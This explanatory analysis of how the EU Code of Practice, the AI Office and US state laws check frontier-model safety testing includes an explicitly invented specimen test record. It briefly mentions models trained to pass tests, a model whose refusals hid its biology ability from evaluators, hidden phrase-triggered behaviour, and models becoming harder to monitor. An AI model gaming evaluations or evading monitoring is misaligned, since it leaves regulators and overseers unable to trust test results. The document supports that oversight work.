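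The six-month rule has three exceptions. A company can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every identified risk. The first exception is a little too generous, because attackers can find better ways to use an unchanged model. The company must also update when testing methods improve, which partly closes this gap if the company notices the improvement.

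#### What the company keeps and what the public sees

Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of their main decisions about risk and why they chose particular methods. The measure doesn't expressly require them to keep every transcript, but they would need enough to answer requests for more samples. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident months later in old transcripts, and a written summary of the test would probably not have revealed it.

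The public gets much less detail than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the company can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken the safeguards if published. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

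### A specimen record

The hospital test plan can show what a useful entry looks like. The plan and all the details below are invented. Suppose the developer ran the test on the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model completed three of the four steps in two of 20 attempts. This reaches the plan's lower threshold, so the developer has to add safeguards.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Finding | The model completed three of the four steps in attempts 6 and 17. It never completed all four. |
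| Scenario | Four people with ordinary computer skills, €20,000 and three months attack a regional hospital. |
| Threshold | Three steps in at least one attempt. The risk committee fixed this on 2 March, a week before testing began. |
| Version tested | Helpful-only version of the release candidate, with its exact identifier and a list of differences from the product. |
| Environment | Imitation hospital networks with working alarms and no internet connection. Nobody was watching the alarms, as they might be at a real hospital. |
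| Elicitation | A publicly available harness, standard security tools and up to €500 of computing per attempt. Scores were still rising slowly when the budget ran out. |
| Scoring | Software logged each completed step. Two specialists then read all 20 transcripts and disagreed about one step in attempt 11, which the developer counted as a failure. |
| Uncertainty | The 95% interval for the rate of completing three steps runs from about 1% to 32%. The rate for all four steps could be as high as 14%. |
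| Result with safeguards | The model completed no more than one step in another 20 attempts. Four specialists then spent 20 business days attacking the filters and never got help with more than two steps. |
| Samples | Five transcripts chosen at random, plus attempts 6, 11 and 17. |
| Decision | Add filters, account monitoring and vetted access, then release. The record names the people who approved this and includes one written objection. |
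| Reasons to reopen | A better public harness, a change to the model's tools, or any later run that completes all four steps. |

The regulator can compare the date of the threshold in this record with the date of the first run to see whether the company moved the threshold after seeing the results. It can also ask an expert to read attempt 11, which would have been a third success if that step had been counted. The rising scores suggest that the model could do more with a larger budget, and the gang could afford much more than €500.

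The record also lets a regulator see that some of the evidence for the safeguards is weak. Two attacks succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with them, but if the safeguards had no effect, both successes would still fall in the unprotected group about one time in four. The 20 days of deliberate attack are therefore much better evidence than the 20 protected runs. A regulator couldn't see this if the company reported only that "successful attacks fell from 10% to 0%".

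Five transcripts drawn at random from the 20 have only a 45% chance of including at least one of the two successes, which are the most important runs. This is why the Code also requires transcripts of any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

The company could have described the same results in one true sentence: "The model did not complete the simulated attack in any of 20 attempts." That sentence omits the lower threshold, the two near successes and the rising scores, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the model needed no extra safeguards.

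### Independent external evaluators

Signatories must normally test the model for each systemic risk themselves and also have independent external evaluators test it. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. They also need significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and good information security. If they need commercially confidential information, they must agree to protect it.

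The Code's examples of suitable qualifications for testing teams include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a published and widely used test, or three years' work in the field. Accepting different qualifications matters because a good hacker may have no degree, and few people have spent long testing AI models for biological risks.

Many evaluators earn money from AI companies, and the Code doesn't specify how much of its income an evaluator can get from one company before it counts as dependent. An evaluator that gets half its revenue from a developer has a reason not to upset that developer, even if the contract guarantees editorial freedom. The developer has to use the qualification criteria to explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report, which gives the AI Office a chance to object.

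External evaluators should get adequate access, information, computing power and time. Where appropriate, access includes the version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and its internal activity. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. A shorter test doesn't automatically break the Code, but the company should have a good reason for it. The company can't store or analyse the evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission. Otherwise, it could train the model on the test questions, which would make later test results unreliable.

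A company can do without external evaluators in two situations. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The second is when it starts looking for evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in the Model Report why it had no evaluator. This exemption is reasonable for a new field with few experts, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept.

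Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to their most capable released versions and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the similarly-safe exemption applies. They must not retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. To keep this protection, evaluators must:

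- avoid intentionally disrupting the service without permission
- avoid intentionally misusing confidential user data, and delete any that they come across as soon as the law allows
- avoid using their access for anything that seriously endangers the public
- avoid using their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

These conditions are mostly sensible, but the Code's ban on retaliation appears among the duties for monitoring after release, and no equally explicit rule covers evaluators who work before release. Those evaluators depend more on their contracts, even though their findings are the most likely to delay a launch.

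### How limited access gives false reassurance

The Code doesn't define "adequate" access in detail. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make the term more precise in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time, and combine these into three levels.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
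|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Evaluators send requests and read answers and reasoning, including from helpful-only versions with filters on or off | Evaluators can also train the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Evaluators can also inspect and change the model's internal activity |
| Information | System instructions, topics in the training data, a list of safeguards and some measures of how well they work | Also detailed testing methods and technical settings | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
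| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The main danger of limited access is a false negative, a test that misses an ability the model has. An evaluator who can only send requests sees a small sample of the model's possible answers, and the result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill in writing those requests.

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts. By the rule of three, an evaluator who can only send requests needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. An evaluator who can also see the model's probabilities could calculate that rate almost at once by supplying the answer and multiplying the probabilities of its successive word fragments. This small change in access can replace weeks of sampling, but only if the evaluator already knows which answer to look for.

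Permission to train the model matters even more for some abilities. gpt-oss scored about 0% on biology questions because it refused to answer them. An outside evaluator without that permission or a helpful-only version could have reported this score accurately and still misled readers about the model's abilities.

Charnock and colleagues argue that access to a model's internal activity would give the most accurate results. The evidence comes from models with published weights, where methods that use this access have uncovered harmful behaviour that ordinary questioning missed. As of January 2026, external evaluators had not tested closed models with this level of access, so the size of the benefit there is uncertain.

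Evaluators also get less time than the Code recommends. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time they can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design a new test or repeat one that went wrong. A short test can also end before anyone finds a serious weakness. This would have happened in Anthropic's public challenge if it had stopped after five days.

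Access, information and time can't fully make up for one another. An evaluator with a month and every internal document may still miss a hidden behaviour triggered only by one odd phrase, and an evaluator with full technical access may not have time to use it in three days. An external report should therefore state the access, information and time the evaluators had. A report that independent experts found no dangerous ability is weak evidence if they had a week with the finished product, but much better evidence if they had a month with a helpful-only version they could retrain.

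Charnock and colleagues think that the Code requires at least Level 1 and that companies could already provide Level 2 safely. The first claim is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that the Code can be read differently. The second seems right for at least some evaluators, since OpenAI has previously let outsiders train its models on their own data and see the probabilities of the models' answers.

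### How the AI Office can check

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand the documentation a company has drawn up and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's purpose and deadline, and mention the fines for wrong or misleading answers.

If that information is insufficient, *Article 92*, also published by the European Commission, lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

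The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access the Commission can request. The list includes:

- the programming interface and the access that the company's own employees have
- the source code and the model's weights
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running

The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, but the company can't impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can require the company to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. With those records, the company might train the model to pass the test. On paper, the regulator can therefore get deeper access than external evaluators had received for any closed model at the time of Charnock and colleagues' review.

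The regulation is also more specific than the Code about independence. When the Commission appoints an expert, it considers shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert. This is probably necessary, because many of the best testers have worked for the companies they would be testing.

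*Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Companies can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, so a company can't safely hide a bad result by obstructing the evaluation.

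The Commission normally has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. Investigative steps such as a request for information restart that period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if a court case suspends it. The ten-year retention period therefore covers most of the time in which the documents could matter. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

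The AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with companies, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues aren't sufficient. Dialogue can resolve misunderstandings quickly, but outsiders can't know what the companies disclosed or whether the AI Office accepted a poor answer.

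#### The first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked companies with systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

The European Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models what access they give external evaluators, how they act on outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, as the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, explained in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She didn't name the companies. Some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.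 A company that ignores a first request can receive a second, and risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one.

The EU sent requests to more than 30 companies in all, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*. Most probably weren't asked about dangerous abilities, since Euractiv reports that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright. The total is therefore a poor measure of how closely the EU is examining adversarial tests.

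Staffing may limit these checks more than the law does. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. A thorough evaluation of one risk can occupy several specialists for a month, and the unit has to cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control for every major developer. Independent experts can help, but AI Office staff still have to choose them and understand their results.

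Three civil society organisations and several researchers and politicians raise the same concern in an open letter that Uuk describes. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If a model's written reasoning becomes less reliable, regulators will learn less from transcripts about why it did something.

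### California and New York

American state laws rely more on publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much third-party evaluators took part. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing these risks.

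New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. California can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while New York can impose up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both amounts are small for a company with billions in revenue.

| | EU, under the Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The AI Office | The public |
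| Test results | Full relevant results and methods | Summaries |
| Sample inputs and outputs | At least five per relevant evaluation | Not required |
| Risk with and without safeguards | Required | Not specifically required |
| External evaluators | Normally required, with exemptions | The company discloses how far they took part |

An advantage of the state laws is that anyone can read and challenge the summaries. California also requires companies to send the state regular summaries of risks from their internal use of models, which can include models that no customer has used. But even an expert can check little in a summary that omits methods and samples. A company could follow the law and still leave readers unsure whether its testers had used a helpful-only version of the model.

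### How complete published reports are

Reviews of published reports have found large gaps. In the Future of Life Institute's comparisons, only three of eight companies described any elicitation method, and only one of seven reported an uplift trial. The others may have done more than they published, but readers can't credit a company for tests it didn't report.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, scores developers on a wide range of disclosures, including those about their data and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, so full disclosure was still far from normal. The fall doesn't prove that any particular company became more secretive, because the researchers had added new criteria and several less open companies.

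STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, focuses on tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts and produced a three-page template that covers how a test relates to a real threat, how the company built and scored it, how hard testers tried to elicit the ability, and how the results compare with human performance. Readers can use the template to find what a report has left out. Charnock and colleagues cite this work as evidence that companies can describe their tests more thoroughly without publishing dangerous details.

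A complete report can still describe a bad test, such as one that assumes an incompetent attacker. But the template would make that assumption visible, so an expert could object to it.

### Secrecy and box-ticking

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. A transcript of a successful test may contain the dangerous instructions that the safeguards are supposed to block, and a description of a filter's weaknesses would help people get around it. Even the probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal details of its design. An evaluator that works for several developers could accidentally pass trade secrets between them.

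These are mostly reasons to control who sees the information. A company can let evaluators use a model through an interface that keeps the weights on its own computers, or show them sensitive documents in a supervised room. It can also issue temporary accounts, record who opens which files, and require confidentiality agreements. The Commission's experts must protect what they learn, and the Commission generally can't disclose business secrets from its proceedings.

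A company can also withhold the questions in a biology test but publish the number of questions, the number of attempts, the model version and the judge's error rate. None of these details would help someone make a weapon, so a company that keeps them secret is more likely to be protecting its reputation than the public.

Box-ticking is a harder problem. Staff who must complete a long report before a launch may copy last year's text and choose tests that are easy to describe. Open-ended testing is especially hard to fit into a form because nobody knows in advance what it will find. Detailed paperwork also costs a small developer proportionally more than a large one, although the Code lets smaller companies provide less detail.

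Regulators could examine a few tests closely without telling companies in advance which ones. This would be a better remedy than removing the requirements, which would leave regulators with even less to check. Suppose a Model Report contains 30 evaluations, five of which are misleading. If the AI Office asked for the complete transcripts of three evaluations chosen at random, it would have a 43% chance of picking at least one misleading evaluation. A small team could manage to review three, and a company facing those odds and a fine of up to 3% of its turnover would have a strong reason to describe all 30 honestly.
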